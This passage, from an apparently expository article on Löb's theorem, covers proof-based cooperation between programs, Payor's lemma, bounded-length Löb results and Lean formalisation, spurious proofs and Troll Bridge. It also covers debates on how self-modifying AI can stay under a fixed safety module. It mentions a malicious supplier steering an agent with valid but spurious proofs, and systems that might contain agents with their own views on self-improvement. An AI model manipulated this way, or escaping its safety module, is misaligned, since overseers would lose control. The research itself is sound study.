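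A modal agent also can't distinguish FairBot from JustBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. The two always act alike, but a program that recognises FairBot's exact code and cooperates with nothing else can exploit JustBot. No modal agent can follow the best policy, which is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot.

Finally, every modal agent is limited in how strong a system it can search for proofs. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent if PA is sound, but proving that WaitFairBot_K cooperates requires proving this consistency, which takes PA+(K+1). A FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) cooperates with WaitFairBot_K, but not with WaitFairBot_(K+1).

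Barasz and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. In the chain of worlds, WaitFairBot_K defects at worlds 0 to K whatever its opponent does, so it behaves exactly like DefectBot there. If K is large, the opponent has settled on defecting by world K, and WaitFairBot_K therefore defects at all later worlds too.

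These results do not rule out every definition of optimality. But according to a later comment on Arbital's page, there is probably no deeply useful one for modal agents, and logical inductors are a better setting for studying decisions.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to cooperation. His lemma states that

if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines.

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
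2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem would give x from line 4, but its proof needs the self-referential sentence ψ and the third derivability condition. Payor's lemma starts from a stronger assumption and needs neither. It therefore also holds in Ahrenbach's logics of belief, which were designed to block Löb's theorem.

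A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives a proof using possible worlds. Suppose the assumption holds at every world and x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so an arrow leads from u to a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning gives an arrow from v to a world where x is false, which contradicts □x at v. The proof works even if the arrows aren't transitive or form infinite chains.

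The lemma suggests a program that cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With P for the program's cooperation and Q for its opponent's, this is

P ↔ □(□P → Q).

The formula describes the same behaviour as FairBot's, although it looks different. If PA proves Q, it also proves □P → Q, so P holds. Conversely, P is equivalent to a statement that something is provable, so by the third condition P implies □P, which in turn implies □□P. Together with □(□P → Q), this gives □Q. So P is equivalent to □Q, which is FairBot's rule. For provability in PA, Payor's lemma gives an easier proof of cooperation between two programs, but not a new kind of program.

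### Groups

The lemma is more useful for larger groups. Suppose that each member of a group has its own theory, which extends PA. Let E be the sentence "everyone cooperates", and let □_E φ mean that every member's theory proves φ. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, each member cooperates if its theory proves

□_E E → E,

which says that if every member can prove that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will. If all the theories prove this, all the members cooperate, so □_E(□_E E → E) → E. Since □_E satisfies D1 and D2, Payor's lemma gives E.

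Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, takes □_E E → E to mean that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The members cooperate because they have verified that the group is trustworthy in this sense. The proof takes about six lines, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. Members could instead follow FairBot's rule and look for proofs that all the others cooperate. They would also cooperate this way, but the proof has to nest one member's reasoning inside another's.

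Commenters on the post worried that □_E E → E is also true if E has no proof, so a member that proved E unprovable would cooperate for a bad reason. This never happens with PA, because by Gödel's second theorem a consistent PA can't prove any sentence unprovable. One reply suggests that the construction may work "just because two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out". The worry is more serious for programs that limit the length of proofs, since PA can often prove that a sentence has no *short* proof.

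Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* simplifies the group's task by adding a shared mechanism M. Each member cooperates if PA proves that M activates, and M activates if PA proves that everyone will cooperate if M provably activates. PA can prove this from the members' code, so M activates and they all cooperate. Payor warns that relying on a central mechanism invites manipulation if its checks are unreliable. He also noticed that the same device can be used to prove Löb's theorem, which made him doubt that his constructions were as different from Löb's as he had hoped. He later added that he thinks they have a better foundation but can't yet explain why.

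### Cooperation with probabilities

Löb's theorem fails for probabilities, which seemed to rule out this kind of cooperation for agents that are merely confident about each other. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* replaces □x with Likely(x), meaning that p(x) is greater than some fixed c between 0 and 1. Its proof assumes that the system can prove two kinds of fact about p:

- if x is a theorem, p(x) = 1,
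- if x → y is a theorem, p(x) ≤ p(y).

D2 does not hold for Likely. If c is 0.9, and x → y and x both have probabilities just above 0.9, the probability of y may be only slightly above 0.8. But line 2 of Payor's proof needs less than D2. Since x → (□x → x) is a tautology, the second assumption guarantees that □x → x is at least as probable as x. The rest of the proof works unchanged.

The post leaves open whether a system can consistently prove both assumptions about its own probabilities. The probability assignment P of Christiano and colleagues does not settle this, because P assigns probability 1 to the statement that p is not both coherent and reflective. We can still check most of the lemma directly for P. Let y be the sentence Likely(x) → x, and suppose that P assigns probability 1 to Likely(y) → x.

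1. If P(x) is above c, P is certain of Likely(x), so y is as probable as x. P is then certain of Likely(y), and hence of x.
2. If P(x) is below c, P is certain that Likely(x) is false, which makes y certain. P is then certain of Likely(y), and hence of x, which contradicts P(x) < c.
3. If P(x) is exactly c, the reflection principle does not say whether P considers Likely(x) true, and neither argument applies.

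So P(x) must be 1, unless it exactly equals the threshold. This is good evidence that the lemma can still hold when stated with probabilities.

If the assumptions hold, a group can cooperate as before, with Likely in place of □_E. The members can have different confidence thresholds, provided that they use the same p and that the sentence they check, Likely(E) → E, uses the highest threshold.

An earlier proposal, NicerBot, estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself and has no obvious extension to something like PrudentBot.

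Probabilities might also make cooperation less fragile. *Comparing Payor and Löb* points out that a proof-based agreement can succeed or fail depending on whether an agent reasons in PA or PA+1, even though the difference should hardly matter to someone who is nearly certain that both theories are sound. But Payor's lemma so far supports only a fixed rule for a game in which everyone already knows what counts as cooperating. The post tries to turn it into a general decision method but does not find one that works with probabilities.

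## Cooperation when proofs have limited length

FairBot relies on an oracle that decides whether PA proves a sentence. A real program has no such oracle, so it has to stop searching at some point and act. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot checks every proof of at most k symbols, cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It is FairBot with a limit on proof length, and Critch had already analysed it under the name FairBot in 2016.

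With a limit of ten symbols, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof about a program is that short. Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of DupocBot do when the limit k is very large, and around 95% predicted that both searches would reach the limit without finding a proof and both programs would defect. In fact they cooperate, but the four-line argument for two FairBots doesn't prove this, because Löb's theorem doesn't bound the length of the resulting proof.

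### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Let □_k φ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. We can't just replace □ with □_k in Löb's theorem, because for any particular k, T proves □_k φ → φ by a finite search, even when φ is ⊥. Critch's version therefore uses a formula p(k) about the number k and requires one proof that covers every k.

If T ⊢ "for every k, □_k p(k) → p(k)", then for some number K, T ⊢ "for every k above K, p(k)".

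For example, let p(k) be ⊥ for every k. The hypothesis is then that T proves Con(T), the statement that no proof of any length ends in ⊥, and the conclusion is that T proves ⊥. So the bounded theorem still implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Critch makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can represent every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
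- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof needs to write out a long expression only once.
- If φ has a proof of at most n symbols, the system can prove □_n φ in at most E(n) symbols, and it can prove this fact about itself. E must grow slowly enough that E(c·log k) is eventually much smaller than k, for every constant c.

The last assumption bounds the length of the proofs that the first and third derivability conditions guarantee. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system, because checking a proof step takes time proportional to its length.

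The proof follows Löb's but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a length g, depending on k, that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g) stays well below k.

1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) for which T proves, for every k, that ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols. T can verify this in E(g) symbols. Putting the two proofs together with line 1 gives a proof of p(k) in about g + E(g) symbols, plus a multiple of log k for writing out k. For large k, the total is below k.
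3. T can carry out step 2, so it proves □_g ψ(k) → □_k p(k) for all large k. By the hypothesis, it also proves □_g ψ(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k).
4. T now has a single proof that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Applying it to one particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols, so for large k the result has fewer than g symbols. T can verify this too, so it proves □_g ψ(k).
5. By steps 3 and 4, T proves p(k) for all large k.

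Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". The code guarantees □_k p(k) → p(k), since a program that finds the proof cooperates. T therefore proves p(k) for all large k. The proof for a particular k takes only about log k symbols, so both programs find one within the limit.

Critch proves that any two programs cooperate if their limits on proof length are high enough and each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does. The programs can have different code and different limits, but each must extend its limit when its opponent's code is long, because the proof has to include that code.

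Critch, Dennis and Russell define several related programs. Each searches proofs of at most k symbols.

| Program | Rule | Two copies, for large k |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | Cooperate only if it proves "my opponent cooperates" | both cooperate |
| CupodBot | Defect only if it proves "my opponent defects" | both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate only if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" | both cooperate |
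| DIMCID | Defect only if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" | both defect |

The theorem also covers a randomized version of DupocBot. This bot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When k is large, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 98% when q is 99%.

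### A concrete proof system

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replace Critch's general assumptions with a particular system, S. Its language is that of arithmetic plus two constants, c_C for "cooperate" and c_D for "defect". Its axioms are those of PA plus one more, which makes one of the constants 0 and the other 1 without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, including those in every formula that a step carries along.

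They then prove what Critch had assumed about E. If φ has a proof of at most n symbols, S can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof is bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in n. This bound grows much faster than n, but it is sufficient because the argument only applies E to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is eventually smaller than k.

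Duclaux and colleagues checked all of this in Lean 4, building on Foundation, Saitou and Noguchi's library of mathematical logic. The development took about two months and has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 96,000 of the lines are for the bound on E. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks every proof, so readers don't have to trust the agents, but they do have to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

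An earlier Lean formalisation, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered all 45 pairings of nine programs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. People wrote those proofs by hand, and an automated pipeline then found proofs of 40 of the 45 results by itself. Duclaux and colleagues consider twelve programs and decide 69 of the 78 pairings.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same limit, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the code of one program gives the code of the other, which suggests an argument from symmetry. Critch and colleagues objected that the exchange leaves the proof checker inside the programs unchanged, so the symmetry isn't perfect.

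In S, the exchange does work for proofs. Take any proof and swap c_C and c_D throughout. The axioms of PA don't mention the constants, and the axiom about the constants treats them alike, so the result is a proof of the swapped sentence with exactly the same length. (For this, S needs to include the axiom in both orders.)

If sentences referred to programs by code numbers, a sentence about DupocBot would still be about DupocBot after the constants were swapped, because swapping them doesn't change a number. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by naming each program with an expression that contains c_C and c_D, constructed so that swapping the constants turns the program's name into the name of its mirror image.

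1. Suppose that DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b.
2. Swap the actions in both programs. Every search for a proof of some sentence becomes a search for the swapped sentence with the same limit, so it succeeds exactly when the original search did. CupodBot therefore plays the opposite of a, and DupocBot plays the opposite of b.
3. These are the same two programs in the same match, so b is the opposite of a. One cooperates and the other defects.
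4. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does, and S is sound. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The result holds for every k, not just for large k. Both searches fail because neither "CupodBot cooperates" nor "DupocBot defects" has a proof of at most k symbols, although both sentences are true. Versions without a length limit have the same outcome. On the chain of worlds for modal agents, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects at world 0, and they do the opposite at every later world.

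The proof depends on the design of S. It doesn't apply to a system whose axioms include the statement that "cooperate" is 0, so Critch and colleagues' objection still applies to such systems.

### A program that always defects

DIMCID is meant to defect only against opponents that would exploit it. Critch and colleagues stated, as an easy example, that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong, because for large k DIMCID defects against every program.

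Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". DIMCID looks for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q". Suppose p has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. Adding a few symbols gives a proof of "p or q". DIMCID finds this proof and defects, so p is true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, S proves p. The argument doesn't depend on whether q is true, so it holds whatever the opponent does.

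The mistake is natural because "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" sounds like a claim about how the opponent would respond. In logic, the sentence is also true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves the sentence, and that makes DIMCID defect. The result also answers another of Critch and colleagues' open questions. DIMCID and DupocBot both defect, because DIMCID always defects and DupocBot therefore never finds a proof that DIMCID cooperates.

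### Why nine pairings stay open

Each of the nine undecided pairings involves DupocBot or CIMCIC, and each depends on whether there is a short proof that some search *fails*. The search may be the opponent's, or DupocBot's or CIMCIC's own search in a match against DefectBot, which some opponents simulate before choosing. S can always prove such a failure by checking every proof within the search's limit. But there are exponentially many of them, and the program that needs a proof of the failure searches only proofs of at most k symbols.

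Such a short proof doesn't always exist. Consider a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows that it does.

DupocBot against CupodTrollBot is a typical pairing whose outcome is an open question. CupodTrollBot defects if it proves that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot's code is different, so CupodTrollBot finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove in k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search of k symbols fails.

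If S could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more lines would turn that proof into a proof of any short sentence, including the one CupodTrollBot looks for. So a proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails is almost a proof that S has no contradiction of that length. Let con(n) be the sentence "S has no proof of ⊥ with n or fewer symbols". DupocBot finds its proof only if S can prove con(n) in about n symbols. Otherwise, its search fails and it defects. When CupodBot plays against CIMCIC, two such searches matter, and three outcomes are possible.

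Nobody knows whether S has proofs of con(n) that short. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the known results on the general problem. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that, for some ε > 0, a theory's shortest proof of its own con(n) has at least n^ε symbols. The argument is a finite version of Gödel's. The sentence "This sentence has no proof of at most n symbols" is true, so any proof of it has more than n symbols. But it follows from con(n) by a short proof, so the proof of con(n) can't be too short. For one kind of proof system, Pudlák raised the bound to about n/(log n)².

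In the other direction, Pudlák proved that PA and ZF have proofs of con(n) whose length in symbols is at most polynomial in n. The method uses partial definitions of truth, which PA also uses to prove that its own finite parts are sound.

The nine pairings depend on what happens between these bounds, close to n. Most results on proof length don't account for differences of this size, because translating a proof between standard systems can change its length by a polynomial factor.

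PrudentBot faced the same obstacle in proving that an opponent's search fails, and it used PA+1 to get around it. Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot with a length limit, but it has to use S for both conditions. It exploits CooperateBot, as it should. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the same open question about con(n).

A stronger theory would help here. Pudlák points out that a theory that proves Con(S) can prove con(n) in about log n symbols, by substituting n into the general statement. But all the programs in Duclaux and colleagues' framework search in S, so the only option is to raise the limit. If DupocBot's limit were a suitable power of CupodTrollBot's, the polynomial bound would let DupocBot prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Raising the limit doesn't help two copies of PrudentBot, because each would need a much higher limit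 than the other. Giving every program the stronger theory for all its searches wouldn't help either, since the programs would then have to prove that searches in the stronger theory fail.

The bounds also matter to someone who doubts that PA is consistent. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who only cares whether PA has a contradiction short enough to find. A proof that PA has no contradiction shorter than n might satisfy her if n were large enough. But Pudlák and others conjecture that in sufficiently weak systems, such proofs must be much longer than n. If they are right, any proof she could read in a system she trusts would only rule out contradictions much shorter than the proof.

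The corresponding question for a stronger theory is whether T can prove in polynomially many symbols that T + Con(T) has no contradiction of length n. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) explains that a negative answer, which logicians expect, would imply P ≠ NP. It also shows that PA has such polynomial-length proofs for a theory stronger than itself, formed by adding to PA a "slow" consistency statement that is weaker than Con(PA).

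### How long the proof of cooperation must be

By the bounded theorem, two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this threshold exists but do not calculate it. Their general bound would give an impractically large value. The argument requires (log₂ k)¹⁶ to be smaller than k, so even if every constant were 1, k would have to be above about 3 × 10³². The shortest proof of cooperation may be much shorter than this bound suggests.

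Levine poses as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of φ can require, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. The step that adds the most length to Löb's proof is the one from ψ to □ψ, where T has to verify that its own proof of ψ exists. That proof contains the k symbols of the original one, so the added length is roughly E(k). The bound of degree 16 therefore suggests that a polynomial is enough for S. Levine also asks for explicit constants, which would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget", and for an actual threshold above which two FairBots with length limits cooperate. As a first step, he suggests running the search for two simple programs in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

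Searching for the proof in alphabetical order takes time exponential in its length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the known proof of cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a good search method could already cooperate on an ordinary computer.

### Simulating the opponent instead

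Programs can also avoid proofs. The simulating program described earlier cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, works out which outcomes programs of this general kind can sustain in equilibrium. According to Levine, supporters of the approach consider it more robust than Löb's theorem and "less mind-bending".

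The computation needed for simulation is also easier to estimate. If ε is 1%, two such programs go through about 100 levels of simulation on average before one of them cooperates outright. But the program cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time, whereas DupocBot never does. Lowering ε makes this less frequent but the simulations longer.

Simulation and proof search are closely related, because the record of a simulation is a proof of what the simulated program does. Duclaux and colleagues include simulators among their twelve programs. One of them avoids the regress by running its opponent only against CooperateBot and copying the result. The difference between the two methods matters most when a search fails. A program that simulates CupodTrollBot can determine that it cooperates without a short proof that CupodTrollBot's search found nothing, but the simulation has to run while CupodTrollBot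 checks exponentially many proofs.

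## Objections to modelling trust as provability

FairBot and its relatives use proofs to predict other programs. An agent can also search for proofs about the results of its own possible actions, but it may then choose badly because of Löb's theorem. Some critics of the proof-based approach think that the Löbian obstacle rests on confusing following a rule with believing a statement. Others think that ordinary software verification already avoids the obstacle, and still others that trust rarely depends on proof at all.

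### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and knows that it will get whichever bill it takes. It searches for proofs in PA of sentences of the form

if the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if it takes the $10, it gets y,

where x and y are each $0, $5 or $10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

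The agent takes the $5, even though this design looks safe. Let P be the sentence in which x is $5 and y is $0.

1. Suppose that PA proves P. The agent then finds a proof that the $5 is better, and takes it.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half, "if it takes the $10, it gets $0", is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so PA proves □P → P.
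4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so the agent takes the $5.

Given the agent's code, P is equivalent in PA to "the agent takes the $5". The agent takes the $5 exactly when PA proves P, so P is a Henkin sentence, one equivalent to its own provability. A proof search with a length limit has the same result if the limit is high enough.

What PA has proved here is true. The proof is valid, but it is called spurious because it relies on the agent not taking the $10 to make the $10 look bad. If the code had instead made the agent take the $10 when it found a proof that the $10 was better, the same reasoning would have produced the right choice.

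The agent could search for proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first comparison it proves. It would then take the $10, because the correct comparison has a very short proof. But in environments that are harder to predict, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives its proofs from outside. If the agent gets a valid proof that some action is best, it takes that action. A malicious supplier can therefore control the agent with proofs that are valid but spurious. Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem of spurious proofs.

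Spurious proofs do not undermine the simple safety rule followed by the agents used to describe the Löbian obstacle, even though those agents also check proofs from an untrusted source. Such an agent needs a proof only about the action it takes. If it performs b after proving "if b takes place, the goal comes true or nothing important changes", then b does take place, and the result is guaranteed if the theory is sound. Spurious proofs mislead agents that *compare* actions, because a comparison includes a claim about an action the agent will reject. The objection therefore makes it harder to replace the safety rule with one that picks the best action.

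### Ways to avoid spurious proofs

One fix for spurious proofs is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. PA proves that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10. If PA also proved that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0, PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, and PA could verify this, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the spurious proof doesn't exist.

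*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes another procedure, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether PA proves that some action leads there, and it takes the first such action it finds. If PA is sound, the agent gets that outcome, because it takes that action. No better outcome has such a proof, because the procedure would have found it first. So the agent takes the $10.

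The procedure needs an oracle for provability, and it helps only when a good action has a provable result. Such proofs may not exist if outcomes are random or if other agents are searching for proofs about the agent using the procedure. The procedure can also give absurd answers about other programs. Suppose a program always picks the worst of three options. PA proves that it never picks the second-best option, so PA also proves "if it picks the second-best option, it gets the best outcome". The procedure may then conclude that the program should have picked the second-best option instead of the best one.

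Even correct predictions can hurt the agent. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human who has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so the human gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

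For agents that use probabilities, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* presents random exploration as the analogue of the chicken rule. The agent occasionally takes each action at random, so it has some evidence about all of them. However, an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken on purpose. For example, an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character might not predict that a security guard will steal on a rare, random occasion, and that theft could benefit the guard. But the interviewer would never hire a guard with a policy of stealing.

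### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that also defeats agents with the chicken rule. An agent can cross a bridge for 10 points or stay where it is for 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Since PA is presumably consistent, crossing is safe.

In a simplified version, the agent crosses exactly when PA proves that crossing is worth 10. PA can then reason as follows.

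1. Suppose that the agent crosses. Then PA proves that crossing is worth 10, and therefore that if the agent crosses, PA is consistent.
2. PA also proves that the agent crosses, because the agent crosses whenever a certain proof exists, and PA can verify that proof.
3. So PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

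PA thus proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent does not cross. Eisenstat's own agent compares all the results it can prove, and the argument about that agent uses Löb's theorem directly.

An agent that needs proof can reasonably refuse to cross, since it can't prove PA consistent. The program at the dam refuses to hand over control for much the same reason. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed seems wrong. It reasons as if crossing would make PA inconsistent, though PA's consistency doesn't depend on who crosses a bridge.

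Some people defend the reasoning because an observer who knew the agent's code and saw it crossing would be right to infer that PA was inconsistent. Demski replies that this is the wrong inference for the agent to use when deciding. He compares the agent to a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger, but rejects the move. She reasons that only weak players endanger their queens, and that a weak player would bungle the remaining moves.

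The mistake is clearer in a version with probabilities. The agent gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes and picks the action with the higher expected value, except that it crosses if it gives crossing probability 0. This exception is called the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
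2. The agent didn't cross for the expected value, which would be −10 against 0 for staying. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2. So it proves that if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, then it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

The agent is now certain that crossing is bad and never crosses. It would refuse even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it never weighs a small risk against the 10 points. In a version of the problem for logical inductors, the agent may cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is sound, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

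Replacing proof with probability doesn't automatically avoid Löb's theorem. Armstrong showed that the theorem has no counterpart for statements about an agent's own probabilities, but the ordinary theorem still applies to an agent that is certain of whatever PA proves.

Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common. The agent could instead consider only what its action causes, since crossing a bridge doesn't cause a contradiction in PA. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that such an agent defects against an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it treats the copy's choice as fixed. Cooperation between programs depends on logical connections that this fix ignores. Demski doesn't expect real agents to meet many trolls. He uses the problem to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently, and no theory so far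 handles all the cases well.

### Following a rule and believing it

Morgan Rogers (2021) argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that artificial agents can rely on their own reasoning without proving it sound, as people do every day. A formal system only manipulates symbols. Something else must connect those symbols to the world, and no proof inside the system can rule out errors in that connection. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling will draw false conclusions about some games even if its logic is sound.

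Rogers concludes that every agent needs to believe that what its logic proves will turn out to be true. This is a belief about the logic and not an axiom in it, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent with this belief can accept a proof from anyone who uses the same logic, for the same reason that it accepts its own proofs. The agent should also test the belief against experience and revise it when the logic fails.

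Demski, replying in the discussion under *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, considered an agent that adds to its logic L the belief that L is sound, giving a logic L′. The agent can now trust others that reason in L, but it reasons in L′ itself, so it still can't trust a copy of itself. Demski distinguished what an agent "alieves", the rules built into how it reasons and acts, from what it believes, which is what it would explicitly endorse. An agent can follow a logic without endorsing it. The obstacle arises when it has to endorse another agent's reasoning in advance.

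Suppose the mathematician with the proof checker follows the rule "when the checker reports a proof of φ, use φ". She needs no axiom for this, and if the checker's theory is sound, every φ she uses is true. But the program at the dam must decide before its successor has proved anything, so it needs the implication □φ → φ. To derive this from the rule, the program would have to suppose □φ and apply the rule to get φ. A rule that can be applied under a supposition is equivalent to the reflection principle, so Löb's theorem applies.

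Rogers suggested that both agents could reason in L′ but accept only proofs in L. Demski thought this left two possibilities. If the first agent may use L′ to justify building the second, and the second may act only on proofs in L, the second is weaker. If both may act only on proofs in L, the first can't justify building the second. Rogers answered that any definition of trust under which an agent fails to trust itself must be a bad one, and that whether a successor acts on its conclusions as promised is a separate question.

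Demski later said he had been too stubborn in insisting on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had claimed only that Löb's theorem *seems* to present one. But Rogers's proposal still does not describe an agent that decides to build a successor for a reason the agent can state.

### Keeping the proof checker fixed

A designer could make that decision on the agent's behalf. In an online debate with Fallenstein about MIRI's research, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, proposed that the designer choose a fixed proof checker and let the agent change its code whenever it supplies a proof that the change is safe.

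In Steinhardt's example, a program wants to replace the function that chooses its actions. It must prove that from some point on, the new function will always yield more utility than the old one would have. No method can settle this for every possible function, but the program can propose functions that are easy to analyse. For instance, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every possible move between groups. Checking the proposal is then a finite calculation. Engineers already use such techniques to verify complex software.

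Fallenstein agreed that useful verification is possible, and said that MIRI's work had started with requiring a proof for each change. The designer believes the scheme is safe because the program accepts only changes with proofs and because what those proofs establish is true. The program needs the same argument, and therefore the reflection principle, when it builds a successor that will build further successors, because nobody can analyse the millionth version in detail.

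Steinhardt found this too abstract. Human reasoning did not seem to him to run into Löb's theorem, and he knew of no concrete program that did. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, but doubted that human reasoning was reliable enough for extensive self-modification. If a simulation of Steinhardt's brain tried to make itself far more intelligent through billions of small changes, Fallenstein expected it either to lose its original values or to stop because it could not be confident enough in each change.

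Another participant imagined a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box. The box also contains a red button that kills a puppy, and a bug-free safety module blocks any action that might press it. The robot may edit its own code only if the module allows the edit. The participant asked whether the module would block the robot from replacing a slow sorting method with a faster one.

Approving the new program need not require a proof that whatever passes the module is safe. The module can prove that both methods always return the same list, so the new program makes the same choices as the old one. This is enough if the standard is that a change must not make the program *less* safe. Milawa approves new proof checkers on a similar basis. But if the robot wants a planner that proposes entirely new recipes, approval would require such a proof, as it does for the faster suggester that keeps the old verifier.

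The designer can remove this difficulty too, by allowing every change that leaves the module in control. People who trust the module then have good reason to trust the robot, and the robot doesn't have to prove anything about the module. For many systems this seems a better solution than any of the logical repairs. It stops working if the robot needs to improve the module itself, or to build a separate machine with a differently written module. Fallenstein had in mind programs that would do such things and would use whatever computing hardware they found. The debate ended without agreement.

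In 2024, a commenter similarly suggested to Demski that researchers assume a fixed top level in a learning system and let everything below it become very capable. Demski was doubtful, because a system whose learned algorithm is unknown might contain agents with their own views on self-improvement.

### Why Demski gave up on the Löbian approach

In the same exchange, Demski said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He expected results based on probability could be strong enough, and he found the solutions "much less suspicious-looking". He also thought maximising expected value describes agents better than searching for proofs does.

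His third reason concerns what to prove. The agents in the Löbian obstacle must prove that every action is safe. Demski would rather have researchers prove safety properties of a whole system, show that these properties survive self-modification under reasonable assumptions, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. Researchers would still need proofs, but the agent could act on probabilities. Demski and colleagues took a first step in this direction with their theorems about updateless agents.

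He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for coordination, where agents benefit from proofs about each other, and hopes to replace Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma. The change of approach seems right for self-trust, since every repair to the proof-based agents lost something important. But the probabilistic Troll Bridge shows that an agent can maximise expected value and still be misled by a Löbian proof.

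### Gödel machines and testing

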